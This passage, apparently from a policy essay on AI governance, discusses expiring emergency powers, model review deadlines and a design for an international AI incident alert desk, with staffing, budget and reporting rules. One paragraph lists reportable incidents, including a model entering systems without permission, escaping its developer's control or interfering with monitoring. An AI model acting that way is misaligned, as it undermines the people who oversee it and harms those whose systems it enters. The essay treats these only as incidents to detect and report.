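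Emergency powers can later be written into an institution's rules or challenged in court, as happened with WHO and the UN Security Council. During the SARS epidemic of 2003, WHO advised travellers to avoid places such as Hong Kong and Toronto, although its members had never clearly given it that power. In 2005 they wrote a similar power into the International Health Regulations. After the attacks of September 2001, the Security Council greatly expanded a list of terrorism suspects whose assets states had to freeze, without giving those people a hearing. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the EU's asset freeze against one of them, Yassin Kadi, and in 2009 the Council created an ombudsperson to review complaints.

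An expiry date can stop a temporary power from becoming permanent by default. WHO's emergency recommendations lapse after three months unless the director-general renews them. But renewal can become a habit. The United States declared a national emergency during the Iran hostage crisis in 1979, and presidents of both parties renewed it every year for more than four decades. An emergency power over AI would be easier to end if each extension needed a vote of the legislature and a published assessment from the evaluator.

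Deadlines also matter because they determine what happens when an agency is too weak to do its job. The American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. This protects companies from endless delay, but a government could let dangerous models through by not hiring enough reviewers. If release required approval instead, a government could block every model the same way. A reasonable compromise would allow release after a missed deadline but require the agency to explain publicly why it had not finished.

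### An alert desk that could lose its largest member

An alert desk for AI incidents would receive warnings, confirm them where it could and pass them on. It would have no power to shut down a model or punish a company, so joining would require less of governments than accepting an international regulator. The following design assumes that the ten members of the evaluators' network set up the desk and that the United States is the largest contributor.

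Three offices, in Singapore, London and Ottawa, would each cover eight hours a day, with two people on duty at a time. If one person works about 1,600 hours a year, each office needs four duty officers. Two analysts at each office would bring the total to 18 staff. At $200,000 each they would cost $3.6 million, and another $1.4 million for secure equipment, premises and exercises would bring the total to $5 million a year. If one host closed its office, the other two would work 12-hour shifts. Each would then need six duty officers, so its two analysts would have to join the rota until the desk could hire replacements.

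No member would pay more than 20% of the budget, and the largest member would host no offices. The table shows what the desk would lose if the United States left and what would keep it running.

| What the desk would lose | What would keep it running |
|---|---|
| $1 million a year | A reserve of $2 million; the other nine members would then pay about $111,000 more each |
| American officials' warnings | Reports from companies, victims and independent researchers |
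| The right to American government data | Reporting laws in other members' markets |
| American specialists | Contracts with universities and nonprofits in several countries |
| Future access to some records | Three copies of the archive, all outside the United States |

The reporting laws are the most important part of the design. Each member would require any company that sells AI in its market to report a serious incident within 24 hours, wherever the company is based. The national evaluator would send the desk a copy of the report. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* reports that the American bill would allow seven days for the first report. That is too slow for an attack still under way, but the bill's plan for a brief first report followed by fuller ones would suit the desk well.

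Companies would report the theft of a model's weights and any case in which a model had entered someone else's system without permission, escaped its developer's control, or interfered with monitoring. If an incident could still be spreading, the duty officer would alert every member immediately, without a vote. Details of an unfixed software flaw would go first to the people who could fix it, because a member might otherwise use those details for an attack. Officers would use a short standard form like the one suggested for a US–China channel.

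A member could leave on 12 months' notice and still choose to receive urgent warnings. This would protect people in that country and make it easier for a later government to rejoin. It would also reduce the pressure to stay, so the desk would reserve its technical analysis for paying members.

The members would test the desk every week and hold a full exercise once a year. Some exercises would run without the largest member, and in others one office would stop responding without warning. The desk would publish how many alerts it sent, how many were false and how long each member took to answer. Its mandate would end after five years unless the members renewed it, so they could let the desk close if they came to think it useless.

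If the Medicare break-in had happened under these rules, OpenAI would have had to report it by 12 August, a day after discovering it, and Australia would have learned of it 29 days earlier than it did. The desk would not have helped during the weeks before OpenAI noticed the break-in. After the United States had left, the desk would also struggle to learn of incidents that stayed inside American laboratories, especially those involving models that companies never sell abroad.
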